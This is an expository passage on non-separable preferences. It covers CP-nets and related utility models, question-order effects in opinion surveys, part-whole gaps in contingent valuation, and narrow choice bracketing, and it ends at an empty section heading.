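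Koriche and Zanuttini proved that no efficient method can learn every acyclic CP-net from corrections alone, that is, by proposing candidates and receiving counterexamples. A shop that watches its customers without asking them anything is in roughly this position. Alanazi and colleagues showed that comparison questions alone are enough, but without corrections, the number of questions can't stay nearly constant as irrelevant features are added.

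These guarantees assume that the person's preferences fit a CP-net without cycles and, in the basic versions, that every answer is correct. Alanazi and colleagues adapted their method for tree-structured CP-nets to allow a limited number of wrong or missing answers. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* also allows for inconsistent answers and reports tests on artificial and real data.

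Learning is harder when the analyst can't choose the comparisons. *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* proved that learning a CP-net from a given set of comparisons is intractable in general. According to Alanazi and colleagues, it remains intractable even when each feature has at most two parents and the outcomes in each comparison differ in at most two features. If the outcomes differ in only one feature, efficient learning is possible.

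Even separable preferences can be hard to learn this way. In *The Complexity of Learning Separable Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, Lang and Mengin studied CP-nets with no arrows and distinguished three ways a CP-net can fit a set of comparisons. The strictest requires the tables to imply every comparison. A looser one requires only that some complete ranking agree with both the tables and the comparisons, and finding a CP-net that fits in this sense is NP-hard. A choice between outcomes that differ in several features shows that some features outweighed others, and the program has to work out which.

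Allen, Siler and Goldsmith (2017), in *Learning Tree-Structured CP-nets with Local Search*, accept an imperfect fit. They have two reasons to learn from past choices and to expect errors in them. Psychologists have found that people's reported preferences often conflict with their choices. And when consumers ranked ten kinds of sushi and rated them a few minutes later, the ratings implied a different order from the ranking in 68 percent of cases.

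Allen, Siler and Goldsmith's program starts with a random tree and repeatedly changes one arrow or table. It usually picks the change that best fits the data, but sometimes makes a random change to avoid getting stuck. A CP-net gains a point for each comparison it implies, loses a point for each one it contradicts, and scores nothing for pairs it leaves unranked. They generated random trees with 10, 15 or 20 features, drew 100 comparisons from each, and corrupted the data at rates of 4, 8 or 16 percent.

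On average, the learned CP-nets implied at least 75 percent as many of the comparisons as the original CP-nets, and they were usually consistent with more of them. This consistency is less impressive than it sounds, because the program was scored on the same comparisons it had learned from, including the corrupted ones. A CP-net that leaves more pairs unranked also has fewer chances to contradict the data. Since all the data came from trees, the experiment doesn't show how well a tree would describe a real customer.

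### Unranked pairs and hidden priorities

The dinner tables rank every pair of dinners except one, or 27 of the 28 possible pairs. They don't rank meat, vegetable soup and white wine against fish, vegetable soup and red wine. The meat dinner has the preferred main course but the wrong soup for it and the wrong wine for the soup, while the fish dinner has the less preferred main course with the right soup and wine. The tables don't include how strong each preference is, so they can't be used to determine whether the main course matters more to the diner than the soup and wine together.

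CP-nets with fewer arrows usually leave many more pairs of outcomes unranked. With no arrows at all, the tables rank one outcome above another only if it is at least as good on every feature. They therefore rank about 11 percent of pairs when there are 10 yes/no features, and about 0.6 percent when there are 20.

Arrows make parents more important than the features that depend on them. Given a meat course, the diner's tables imply that the right soup with the wrong wine is better than the wrong soup with the right wine. This follows from the diner's answer that with meat they prefer fish soup to vegetable soup *whatever the wine*.

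A diner asked "fish soup or vegetable soup?" might picture each soup with the wine that suits it, and so compare fish soup and white wine with vegetable soup and red. An analyst who treats the answer as an all-else-equal preference will then derive a priority that the diner may not have. Stating the parents' values removes one source of ambiguity, but the diner still has to understand that everything else, including the features further down the graph, stays fixed.

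### People who want features to match

Some people have no unconditional preference to start from. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and who also wants meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white. The preference for each feature depends on the other, so the graph contains a cycle. No CP-net without cycles can represent these preferences.

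The same problem arises for people who want features *not* to match, such as the resident whose answers about the pool and the court changed with the baseline. This resident wants each project only if the town doesn't build the other. An analyst can still fill in the two tables, which imply that either project alone is better than both or neither. But the tables don't rank the pool against the court, so the town learns that it should build one project but not which one.

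Such preferences aren't rare among the possible rankings. Of the 16 non-separable rankings for two yes/no features, 8 have a dependence in one direction and 8 in both. CP-nets without cycles therefore cover 16 of the 24 rankings, twice as many as separable preferences. The share they cover falls steeply with more features, as Goldsmith and colleagues note.

Boutilier and colleagues found it hard to think of natural examples with cycles in many domains. They argue that a cycle makes all its features equally important, which is unusual. It may be less unusual in public decisions, where one project can make another redundant, as with the pool and the court. Boutilier and colleagues' main remedy for a cycle is to merge its features into one. The matching diner would then rank four combinations of food and wine directly. That works for two features, but merging ten yes/no features would create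 1,024 values to rank.

Indifference makes matching harder still. Suppose a diner doesn't mind whether they have meat or fish, as long as the wine is red with meat and white with fish. In the tables, "doesn't mind" means that meat and fish are equally good with *any* given wine. Meat with red is then better than meat with white, which is as good as fish with white. Fish with white is better than fish with red, which is as good as meat with red. The tables therefore imply that meat with red is better than itself, even though the diner's wishes are consistent.

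### Adding strengths of preference

A UCP-net, which Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013) propose in *UCP-Networks*, keeps the arrows but replaces each table of preferences with a table of scores. The utility of an outcome is the sum of one score for each feature, where the score depends on the feature's own value and its parents' values. For the dinner,

$$u = f_1(\text{main}) + f_2(\text{soup}, \text{main}) + f_3(\text{wine}, \text{soup}).$$

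Suppose meat earns 10 points, the right soup for the main course earns 4, the right wine for the soup earns 2, and every other value earns nothing. Of the two dinners that the CP-net couldn't rank, meat with vegetable soup and white wine scores 10, and fish with vegetable soup and red wine scores 6. If meat earned only 5 points, the fish dinner would score higher, 6 to 5. The diner would give the same five answers in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires a question about how strong the preferences are.

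With the scores, a program can compare any two outcomes by addition, and it can still find the best one by following the arrows. But each parent has to outweigh the features that depend on it. If meat earned only 3 points, the diner would prefer fish to meat whenever the soup was vegetable, because the 4 points for the right soup would outweigh the 3 for meat. The main course and the soup would then depend on each other, and the graph would have a cycle. The paper gives an example in which two features score 9 or 8 when they match and 1 or 2 when they don't. No UCP-net can represent it unless the analyst merges the features.

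The extra questions concern trade-offs. In *UCP-Networks*, the analyst first uses small gambles to find how the values in each row of a table compare, then finds weights that put all the rows on one scale. The person might give an upper or lower limit for a weight, say how many times larger one weight is than another, or choose between two possible actions. The analyst can stop once the most the person could lose by following the current recommendation is acceptably small. To choose between the two dinners, the analyst only needs to know whether meat is worth more than the right soup and the right wine together.

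Generalized additive independence drops the arrows. It says that utility is a sum of scores for groups of features, and that the groups may overlap:

$$u(x) = u_1(x_{I_1}) + \dots + u_m(x_{I_m}),$$

where $x_{I_j}$ is the part of the outcome that belongs to group $j$. No feature has to outweigh another, so a group made up of main course and wine can represent the diner who wants them to match. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, state the condition for this form. The person must be indifferent between any two gambles that give the same chances for every combination within each group.

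Take the groups {main, soup} and {soup, wine}, and keep the soup fixed as vegetable. One gamble gives an even chance of meat with red wine or fish with white. Another gives an even chance of meat with white or fish with red. Both gambles give the same chances for each pairing of main course and soup and each pairing of soup and wine, so if these groups are right, the person must be indifferent between them. Someone who wants red wine with meat won't be indifferent, and the analyst will have to put main course and wine in the same group.

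Overlapping groups make elicitation difficult because a group's score has no meaning by itself. If an analyst added 5 points to every combination with fish soup in the first group and subtracted 5 from every combination with fish soup in the second, no dinner's total would change. So asking "How good is meat with fish soup?" can't determine the first group's score.

Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by holding the neighboring features at reference values. With the wine fixed as red, the analyst asks whether the person would rather have meat with vegetable soup for certain, or a gamble between the best and worst combinations of main course and soup. If dessert interacts only with wine, the analyst can leave it out of the question. After scoring each group this way, the analyst asks a few questions about complete outcomes to put the groups on a common scale. In a test problem with 26 features,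 their program chose questions fast enough for a live session with a user.

These questions take less effort than ranking every outcome, but the analyst must already know which features belong together. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) assumes the groups are known and leaves finding them, along with experiments with human decision makers, to later work. CP-nets and their relatives record whatever dependencies a person happens to have, while *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) addresses which features a person *should* value independently, given what causes what. If its condition is sound, an analyst could use causal knowledge to decide which dependencies not to ask about.

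Another recent approach lets people describe the dependencies in their own words. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), students write a free-text account of the courses they want, and a language model then answers questions comparing whole bundles of courses on their behalf. The model is prompted to consider complements and substitutes before it chooses. This spares the student most of the questions and doesn't require a graph or groups. But the model can only account for interactions that the student mentions or that it can guess. In the experiments, language models also simulated the students, writing their descriptions from known utility functions, so the results don't show how many interactions real students would mention.

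## Survey answers that depend on other issues

Opinion surveys usually ask about one issue at a time without stating a baseline, so respondents have to assume one. Earlier questions can affect what they assume. In a 1948 experiment that Stark et al. describe, 37 percent of Americans said the United States should let in Communist reporters to send news to their home countries. The figure was 73 percent among people who had first answered a question about American reporters in Communist countries.

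In the 2001 article *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses*, the political scientist Dean Lacy argued that non-separable preferences can cause order effects like this one. According to Wikisum's *Lacy*, a set of old student notes on the article, many Americans wanted Communist countries to admit American reporters in any case, but wanted to admit Communist reporters only in return. Someone who assumed that Communist countries would keep American reporters out would say no to Communist reporters. If the same person had just said that American reporters should get in, they might treat that as settled and say yes.

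### Lacy's model of a survey answer

In Lacy's model, a person answers questions about two issues, $j$ and $k$. If the question about $j$ comes first, they answer it based on what they believe the status quo on $k$ to be. If the question about $k$ comes first, they answer the question about $j$ as if their own reply on $k$ were the new policy. The order of the questions changes their answer on $j$ if and only if their preference on $j$ depends on $k$ and their reply on $k$ differs from the status quo they perceive.

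Lacy (2001), in *Errata*, restated this result, because the journal had printed the original article without any of its "not equal to" signs. The correction also derives the result from a quadratic utility function. If $x_j$ and $x_k$ are the policies on the two issues, the person's utility is

$$U = -\left[a_{jj}(x_j-\theta_j)^2 + 2a_{jk}(x_j-\theta_j)(x_k-\theta_k) + a_{kk}(x_k-\theta_k)^2\right].$$

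Here $\theta_j$ and $\theta_k$ together are the package the person likes best. The positive weights $a_{jj}$ and $a_{kk}$ describe how much the person minds missing the ideal on each issue, and $a_{jk}$ is the interaction, which is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. To find the best policy on $j$ for a given policy on $k$, hold $x_k$ fixed and set the derivative with respect to $x_j$ to zero. This gives

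$$x_j = \theta_j - \frac{a_{jk}}{a_{jj}}(x_k-\theta_k).$$

A person who hears the question about $j$ first uses the perceived status quo $s_k$ in place of $x_k$. A person who has already answered the question about $k$ uses their reply $r_k$. Subtracting the first answer from the second leaves

$$-\frac{a_{jk}}{a_{jj}}(r_k - s_k),$$

which is zero only if there is no interaction or the reply on $k$ equals the status quo.

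For example, suppose a person would most like taxes to rise by 10 percent and education spending by 20 percent, and believes that neither is about to change. Let $a_{jj} = a_{kk} = 1$ and $a_{jk} = -0.5$. For every point by which education spending falls short of their ideal, they then want taxes half a point lower, and the same holds the other way round. If the survey starts with taxes, the person answers $10 + 0.5 \times (0 - 20) = 0$. The other answers follow in the same way:

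| Order | Answer on taxes | Answer on education |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes first | no change | +15 percent |
| Education first | +7.5 percent | +15 percent |

The order changes the answer on taxes but not on education. When taxes come first, the person asks for no change, which is what they already expected, so the education question has the same baseline in both orders. Neither order produces the package the person likes best.

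The same person's answers can also change from one year to the next. If they come to believe that the government is about to raise education spending by 20 percent, they will ask for a 10 percent tax rise even when the tax question comes first. A pollster would record a change of opinion on taxes, although the person's preferences are the same.

### The Franklin County survey and two experiments

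Lacy tested the model with a telephone survey of randomly chosen residents of Franklin County, Ohio. A researcher can detect non-separable preferences by asking the same question with different stated baselines, as Lacy and Niou did. *Quantum like modelling of the non-separability of voters' preferences* (2014) describes an interview study of this kind with about 930 people before the 1996 US election. Interviewers first asked which party would be best for managing Congress, and later asked them again, supposing that either Bill Clinton or Bob Dole was president.

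Lacy's article also uses control of Congress as an example. Wikisum reports that 40 percent of respondents wanted a Republican Congress and 23 percent wanted a Democratic one, whichever party held the presidency. Another 18 percent wanted different parties to control Congress and the presidency, and 19 percent wanted the same party to control both. These last two groups, 37 percent in all, had non-separable preferences.

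An order effect might still not show up in the totals for such a question. If everyone became convinced that the next president would be a Democrat, the 18 percent would favor a Republican Congress and the 19 percent a Democratic one, and the two shifts would almost cancel out. An order effect appears in the totals only if most people with non-separable preferences link the issues in the same direction.

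In Franklin County, much of the public had non-separable preferences on a wide range of issues. Question order affected the total results on issues where people had such preferences, but not on issues where most people's preferences were separable. According to Wikisum, these effects were strongest for the pairs of issues with the largest shares of non-separable preferences. Individuals with non-separable preferences also changed their answers more when the question order changed than those with separable preferences did.

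Respondents' political information made little difference. The survey measured it by asking what job Al Gore held, which party controlled the House of Representatives and which party was more liberal. Wikisum's complaint that this is mostly a civics test seems fair, since a person could answer all three questions correctly without knowing anything about the policies in the survey.

Lacy's two later experiments, in *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses*, also tested partisanship and ideology as rival explanations for why answers changed with the order of the questions, and neither explained it. Both were plausible because a committed partisan can adopt the party's position whatever the last question was about, while someone in the middle has no such shortcut.

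The result for ideology is useful because ideology and non-separability are related. In the 2004 survey by Lacy and Niou, 59.5 percent of moderates had non-separable preferences on taxes given education spending, compared with 48.5 percent of everyone else. Non-separable preferences were more common among moderates on nine of the twelve issues. If moderates' answers change more with question order, a researcher who looked only at ideology could mistake the effect of non-separable preferences for indecision.

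### Other explanations for order effects

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, offer a different explanation, in which people hold several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer according to whichever ones are on their minds. A question about taxes might make people think about cost and so ask for less education spending, even if they didn't care how the two policies were combined. According to Wikisum, Lacy objects that this account doesn't predict whose answers will change most, beyond suggesting that well-informed people are more consistent. On that point, his own results favor his model.

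The two explanations are hard to separate, though. Someone whose preferences on taxes and education spending are linked is also more likely to think of one when a question mentions the other, so both explanations predict order effects in much the same people. The second condition in Lacy's result suggests a sharper test. A person who wants taxes to stay as they are should give the same answer on education in either order, even if hearing the tax question first makes them think about cost.

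Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig proposed in 1983 that people follow a norm of even-handedness. Someone who has just demanded access for American reporters may feel obliged to offer Communist reporters the same. If the person wants equal treatment, their preference is non-separable. But they may only want to avoid looking inconsistent to the interviewer, and then their second answer is a poor guide to the policy they want.

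Surveys may also create the links they measure, if people make up their preferences on the spot. Lacy's *Does Answering Survey Questions Create Nonseparable Preferences?* tested this with a randomized experiment. At the start of a survey, respondents were randomly assigned one of eight issues and listed the other issues it brought to mind. They then answered questions about thirteen political issues, some of which explicitly linked one issue to another. At the end, they made another list for a different one of the eight issues.

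The lists at the end of the survey didn't differ from those at the start, as they should have if the questions had taught people to connect issues. Lacy takes this as support for the view that political attitudes exist before the survey. But a connection that affected the next answer could have faded by the end, so the experiment is better evidence against a lasting change than against a brief one.

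Even so, a large part of the variation in survey answers has nothing to do with other issues. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 percent of respondents changed their answer. The rate would be the same if everyone chose their favored option about 87 percent of the time.

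Most of these questions asked people to choose between complete profiles, such as two candidates with several listed characteristics. Both copies of a question listed the same characteristics, so interactions between those characteristics can't explain why people switched. Jenke and King also tested whether passing considerations were responsible, by putting the same question immediately before both copies. This should have made people's answers more consistent, but consistency barely changed. The added questions did influence how people answered, so earlier questions can have an effect, but differences in what people have just been thinking about don't explain most of the switching.

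Jenke and King conclude that much of the switching comes from randomness in people themselves. In one of their tests, respondents learned that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice for them and the country, and Candidate B a one in four chance. They then voted for four offices. Always choosing A gives the best chance of being right, but 45 percent of respondents split their votes between the two.

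Randomness of this kind can't explain why 37 percent of one group and 73 percent of another would admit Communist reporters, because it would affect both groups equally. But it can make separable preferences look non-separable. Someone who gives different answers about taxes under two levels of education spending may have linked preferences or may just be inconsistent.

### How common non-separable policy preferences are

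Lacy and Niou's 2004 survey covered twelve issues, each paired with one other. This table gives the share of respondents with non-separable preferences for some of the pairs:

| Preference on | Given | Positive complements | Negative complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Education spending | 46.7% | 7.2% |
| Education spending | Taxes | 42.2% | 8.2% |
| Medicare spending | Defense spending | 18.5% | 17.6% |
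| Immigration | National health care | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| National health care | Immigration | 2.3% | 15.8% |
| Same-sex marriage | Same-sex adoption | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Background checks for gun owners | Assault weapons ban | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Random answers should produce about as many apparent positive complements as negative ones. Even if all of the 7.2 percent in the top row answered carelessly, and a similar number of the 46.7 percent did too, that would leave almost 40 percent of respondents who really wanted taxes to rise and fall with education spending. The figures for Medicare and defense are less informative, because they could reflect either inconsistent answers or two groups with opposite preferences, perhaps people who see the programs as rivals for the same money and people who want government to spend more or less on everything.

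*It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) assumes separable preferences in its model of voting. It defends the assumption by noting that voters' preferences are separable more often than not, even on related issues such as abortion and welfare for families with children. In the 2004 survey, most respondents had separable preferences on ten of the twelve issues, all except taxes and education spending. But the survey paired each issue with only one other, so it would have missed, for example, anyone whose view of immigration depended on taxes.

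Researchers can also estimate interactions from people's votes. In *Multidimensional spatial voting with non-separable preferences*, Stoetzer and Zittlau used surveys from three elections to place voters and parties on a left-right economic scale and a liberal-conservative cultural scale. They fitted a model of vote choice with an interaction between the two scales, and rescaled the interaction so that −1 meant perfect complements and 1 meant perfect substitutes. The estimate was 1 for the Netherlands in 1979, 0.67 for the United States in 2008 and 0.49 for Germany in 2009, although the last two were very uncertain.

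These voters treated the two scales as substitutes. For example, a voter in the center might have to choose between two parties that are equally far to the right on economics. If one party shares the voter's cultural views and the other is somewhat more liberal, the voter may prefer the more liberal one, because its cultural position makes up for its economic one. In the Dutch data, a model without the interaction gave cultural issues no weight. With the interaction, they had a weight of 0.38, compared with 0.92 for economic issues.

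However, the interaction barely improved predictions. The model's expected share of correctly predicted votes rose from 49 to 50 percent in the Netherlands and from 75 to 76 percent in the United States, and stayed at 60 percent in Germany. Stoetzer and Zittlau also assumed that the interaction was the same for every voter in a country, so their estimates don't show how many people have non-separable preferences.

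Some recent evidence about public budgets favors simple addition. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) tested which of two rules participants followed when choosing between budgets that differed from their ideal one. One poll, with three-issue budgets, compared an additive rule with a rule for perfect complements. The additive rule sums the gaps between the actual and ideal amounts for each issue. The other rule judges a budget only by the issue that gets the smallest fraction of its ideal amount.

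Of the 32 participants, 26 mostly followed the additive rule, including seven who did so in every choice. Nobody followed the rival rule in 80 percent or more of their choices. The poll was small and tested only an extreme kind of interaction, in which extra money is worthless unless it goes to the issue that is furthest behind. It could easily have missed milder interactions, like the one between taxes and education spending.

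### Testing CP-nets on people

A survey researcher can measure one interaction at a time, but a CP-net needs the full set of a person's dependencies. In *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling*, Allen, Chen and colleagues (2015) argue that predicting past choices isn't enough to test such models, and that researchers should also run controlled experiments with people. Researchers may bias old data while cleaning it or mistake a correlation for a cause, and the data may come from a different setting than the one the model is meant for. The paper argues for such experiments more than it evaluates CP-nets, and it describes the design of one to show how many hurdles there are in testing whether people's preferences fit a particular mathematical model.

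*Tutorial* (Allen 2016) describes a task in which participants made a series of choices and then had to draw "a map of how you made your decisions". They drew this map, a CP-net, by filling in a template with a diagram and tables. Allen mentions the task alongside the frequent claim that CP-nets are "easy to elicit". Comparing the map with the choices can show whether people can describe how their own preferences depend on one another.

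When people describe their preferences freely, they mention interactions. Armengol and Puyol-Gruart (2015), in *A Simple Experiment to Guide the Design of a Preference Model*, gave five volunteers a list of actors, actresses, directors and genres and asked about their taste in films. One volunteer said Alfred Hitchcock, John Huston and George Cukor were good directors, but their films were much better with Grace Kelly in the lead. The same person found thrillers much better with Cary Grant or Sean Connery. Another volunteer liked particular couples, such as Humphrey Bogart with Lauren Bacall, and certain actresses in certain genres.

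Armengol and Puyol-Gruart translated the first volunteer's statements into rules of logic and got a contradiction. One rule ranked Hitchcock's *To Catch a Thief*, which stars Grace Kelly, above his *North by Northwest*, which stars Cary Grant. Another ranked them in the opposite order. The researchers concluded that they couldn't keep both statements, and dropped the one about Kelly.

The volunteer was probably not being inconsistent. The researchers' table lists James Stewart as the star of *To Catch a Thief*, but the film stars Cary Grant and Grace Kelly, so it satisfies both statements and there is no contradiction. Even with the wrong cast, the contradiction arises only because the researchers took "better with Grace Kelly" to mean that any film with her by those directors is better than any of their films without her. A CP-net would instead record the statement as a preference for Kelly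 when all else is equal. That preference doesn't rank a film with Kelly but not Grant against a film with Grant but not Kelly, so the researchers would have had to ask the volunteer which actor mattered more.

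## Valuing parts and valuing wholes

Another way to look for interactions is to price each part of something, price the whole, and compare the two. Environmental economists have done this more than anyone, because governments need values for things that nobody sells, such as clean air. In a contingent valuation survey, the researcher describes a public good and asks people how much they would pay for it.

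### Why too many projects pass

In 1981, a US executive order required federal agencies to show that the potential benefits of a major regulation outweighed its costs. Analysts usually split a complex policy into components, had separate teams value each one as if it were the only change, and added up the results. Hoehn and Randall (1985), in *A Theory of Benefit Cost Analysis for Complex Regulatory Programs*, argue that this method tends to overstate benefits, even when the components are unrelated.

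The reason is that people pay for every project out of the same income. Suppose a resident has $1,000 to spend, and each of ten unrelated projects is worth a tenth of whatever money the resident has left. (This follows from an additive utility, the logarithm of the resident's money plus a fixed amount for each project.)

| Projects | Sum of separate values | Value of the package |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
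| 2 | $200 | $190 |
| 3 | $300 | $271 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $651 |

If each project costs the resident $80, each of the ten passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since each is worth $100 by itself. But the ten together cost $800 and are worth only $651. An analyst who valued them in sequence, deducting the payment for each project before asking about the next, would get $100, $90, $81 and $73 for the first four, and would approve only the first three.

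Hoehn and Randall prove that unrelated projects always compete in this way when utility is additive. They also show that the error doesn't average out over a long list of proposals. The sum of separate values grows with every proposal that people would pay at least some minimum amount for, but people can't pay more than they have. With 11 projects, the resident's separate values would add up to $1,100, which is more than all their money.

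Adding separate values understates the harm of a policy that takes several things away, just as it overstates the benefit of one that provides them. By the same formula, the resident would need $111 in compensation for losing one project and $235 for losing two, more than twice as much. Direct links between projects can make these errors larger or smaller, and strong complements can reverse them.

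When Hoehn and Randall applied both methods to an air quality program, separate valuation overstated the total benefit by about 35 percent and some components by more than 400 percent. To avoid this error, they suggest that the analyst either ask about the whole package at once or value the components in sequence, starting each time from the situation the previous ones have created. Every order gives the same total, but a component's value depends on its place in the sequence.

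### Embedding

A much-discussed study by Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch, *Valuing Public Goods* (1992), found gaps that are harder to explain. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, describes their telephone survey of greater Vancouver residents. One group gave a value for a long list of environmental services, including parks, clean air, waste disposal and disaster preparedness. They then said how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of the preparedness money to rescue equipment and personnel. A second group started with disaster preparedness, and a third valued only rescue equipment and personnel.

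| Mean value of | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

People valued rescue equipment at $123 on its own and at $14 as part of the full list. Kahneman and Knetsch called this kind of result embedding. People who valued the full list also offered about as much as people who valued only the rescue equipment, and the two groups' medians weren't statistically different.

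Hoehn and Randall's theory predicts some fall in value, but the budget can't account for one this large. If a household with an income of $40,000 followed the same rule as the resident above, spending $122 on everything else would lower the value of rescue equipment by less than 50 cents. Substitution might explain part of the difference, since someone who expects better preparation for disasters may see less need for rescue teams. But it is hard to see why clean air and parks would make rescue teams almost worthless. The survey's design may also have contributed, because the first group had to divide a fixed sum among many services.

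Kahneman and Knetsch proposed that people were buying moral satisfaction, which a small good cause can provide as well as a large one. Defenders of the method blamed the surveys. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* recounts their argument that respondents can confuse the good with a larger or smaller one, especially when the survey describes it badly. People may also actually value a larger program less. Bishop cites a study in northern Wisconsin, then home to about 200 wolves, in which residents would pay more to increase the number to 300 than to 800. Many of them thought 800 wolves would endanger pets, livestock and deer.

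Moral satisfaction can't be the whole explanation, because the same gaps appear when people buy things for themselves. In *Does Part-Whole Bias Exist?*, Bateman, Munro and colleagues (1997) ran an experiment with meal vouchers. According to The Independent, volunteers received cash, and some also received a voucher for a main course, a dessert or both at a pizza restaurant. They then named the most they would pay for another voucher. A random draw set the actual price, and they bought the voucher with real money only if that price was no higher than their maximum, which made it best to answer honestly. The values of the parts consistently added up to more than the value of the whole.

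Clark and Friesen (2008), in *The causes of order effects in contingent valuation surveys*, removed the budget and substitution as possible causes of order effects. Participants valued each bundle of goods as an alternative to the others, so they never had to imagine already owning or paying for one while they valued the next. The smallest bundle was ten small containers of orange juice, a larger one added pens and correction tape, and the largest also included a disposable camera. The order of the questions still affected participants' answers when the goods were for their own use, but Clark and Friesen found no such effect when the goods were going to charity. The moral satisfaction theory would suggest the opposite pattern.

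The cause of insensitivity to quantity remains uncertain. Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments whose results were generally inconsistent with two explanations, budget limits and the pleasure of contributing.

### Adding-up tests

Since substitution can make separate values add up to more than the whole, a fair test has to value the second part from a baseline where the first is already in place and paid for. For two goods, the requirement is

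$$\text{WTP}(1) + \text{WTP}(2 \mid 1 \text{ provided and paid for}) = \text{WTP}(1 \text{ and } 2),$$

where WTP is willingness to pay. The resident above passes, since $100 + $90 = $190. Peter Diamond, an economist critical of contingent valuation, proposed this adding-up test in 1996.

Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, applied an adding-up test to a package of water quality improvements. One group of respondents valued the whole package, and four other groups each valued one successive increment. The values for the four increments totaled $610, compared with $201 for the whole package. They concluded that either the survey hadn't produced truthful answers or people's real preferences didn't fit standard economic theory.

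Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations"*, objected that the survey never told respondents they had already paid for the earlier increments, so they may have valued each increment as a separate project. Ordinary substitution would then make the sum too high. He also questioned the data because, among people asked about the whole package, 61 percent would pay $45 but 69 percent would pay $80. Only carelessness or chance in a small sample could explain why more people accepted the higher price.

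Whitehead re-estimated the values in three other ways. The parts added up to more than the whole each time, by between $168 and $680, but in two of the three the gap was no longer statistically significant. In *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024), written after Desvousges and colleagues replied, he conceded a statistical mistake. He recalculated the range of plausible values for the whole package as $234 to $2,062 and noted that the sum of the parts, $1,114, fell inside it.

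A range that wide is a good reason to doubt that the data failed the test, but it is hardly evidence that people's values add up. Both sides also had a stake in the method, which governments can use to claim damages after an oil spill. According to Whitehead, BP funded his opponents' work, and he had consulted for the state of Florida on damages from BP's Deepwater Horizon spill. In *On Adding-Up as a Validity Criterion for Stated-Preference Studies*, Bishop and Boyle (2021) accept that the test has a sound basis in theory, but warn that it needs extra assumptions about preferences and makes surveys more demanding. A respondent has to imagine receiving and paying for something that doesn't exist before valuing the next thing.

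### Deciding one choice at a time

Psychologists and economists have found a similar problem in choices about money, where it is easier to say what counts as a mistake. Choice bracketing is the way people group decisions. Someone who brackets broadly considers the combined result of several decisions, while someone who brackets narrowly makes each decision separately.

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices:

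- A: a sure gain of $240, or B: a 25 percent chance to gain $1,000.
- C: a sure loss of $750, or D: a 75 percent chance to lose $1,000.

Most people took the sure gain in the first choice and the gamble in the second, and 73 percent chose both A and D. Together, A and D give a 25 percent chance of gaining $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent chose B and C, which together give a 25 percent chance of gaining $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, so they are $10 better either way. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another group the two combinations already added up, everyone chose the better one.

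In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with real money. More than a quarter of their laboratory participants still chose A and D, as did about two-thirds of survey respondents given a hypothetical version. Again, the mistake largely disappeared when participants saw the combinations.

Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved that almost any consistent attitude to risk can lead a narrow bracketer into such a mistake. The exception is constant absolute risk aversion, in which a person's willingness to take a given gamble doesn't depend on how much money they have. Their utility for an amount of money $w$ can then take the form $-e^{-rw}$, where $r$ is positive and measures how much they dislike risk. If $X$ and $Y$ are the results of two independent gambles, the expected utility of taking both is

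$$E\left[-e^{-r(X+Y)}\right] = -E\left[e^{-rX}\right]\,E\left[e^{-rY}\right].$$

This person's preferences over the two gambles are separable, because whichever gamble gives the best value of the first factor is best whatever the second factor is, so they lose nothing by deciding one at a time. For anyone else, there is some pair of simple choices in which deciding separately leads to a worse combination than another available one.

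A dominated choice shows that someone didn't bracket broadly, but not that they completely ignored the other decision. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2024), Andrew Ellis and David Freeman designed tests that can distinguish ignoring the other decision from partly considering it. Their participants divided money between risky investments, divided money between other people, or shopped for imaginary goods whose cash value depended on the final bundle. In each experiment, participants made several decisions at once, and all of them affected the final result.

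Between 40 and 43 percent of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, and between 0 and 16 percent with broad bracketing. After adjusting for how many patterns of choice each model allows, Ellis and Freeman found that narrow bracketing best described 74 percent of participants, broad bracketing 13 percent, and something in between 6 percent. The shopping result is especially informative because Ellis and Freeman set the payoffs, so participants had no private reason to treat the purchases as unrelated.

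All this makes interactions harder to detect. If a person gives the same answer about the pool with the court and without it, their preferences may be separable, or they may have ignored the court. Tversky and Kahneman told their participants to look at both decisions before making either, but this didn't help most of them. The respondents in Lacy and Niou's survey did change their answers when the interviewer stated a level of education spending, so people can use a baseline. But the link between taxes and spending is familiar, and the analyst may need to show people the finished combination when the link is less obvious.

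An answer given after seeing the whole is not always better than the earlier one. With the gambles, the revised answer is clearly better because nobody could have a good reason to prefer $10 less. Most cases offer no such proof. Someone who changes their mind about a park after seeing the full budget may have noticed a real interaction, or may just have been put off by the total. A sensible check is to show the person the combination their separate answers produce and ask whether they would accept it.

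### Options alone and options side by side

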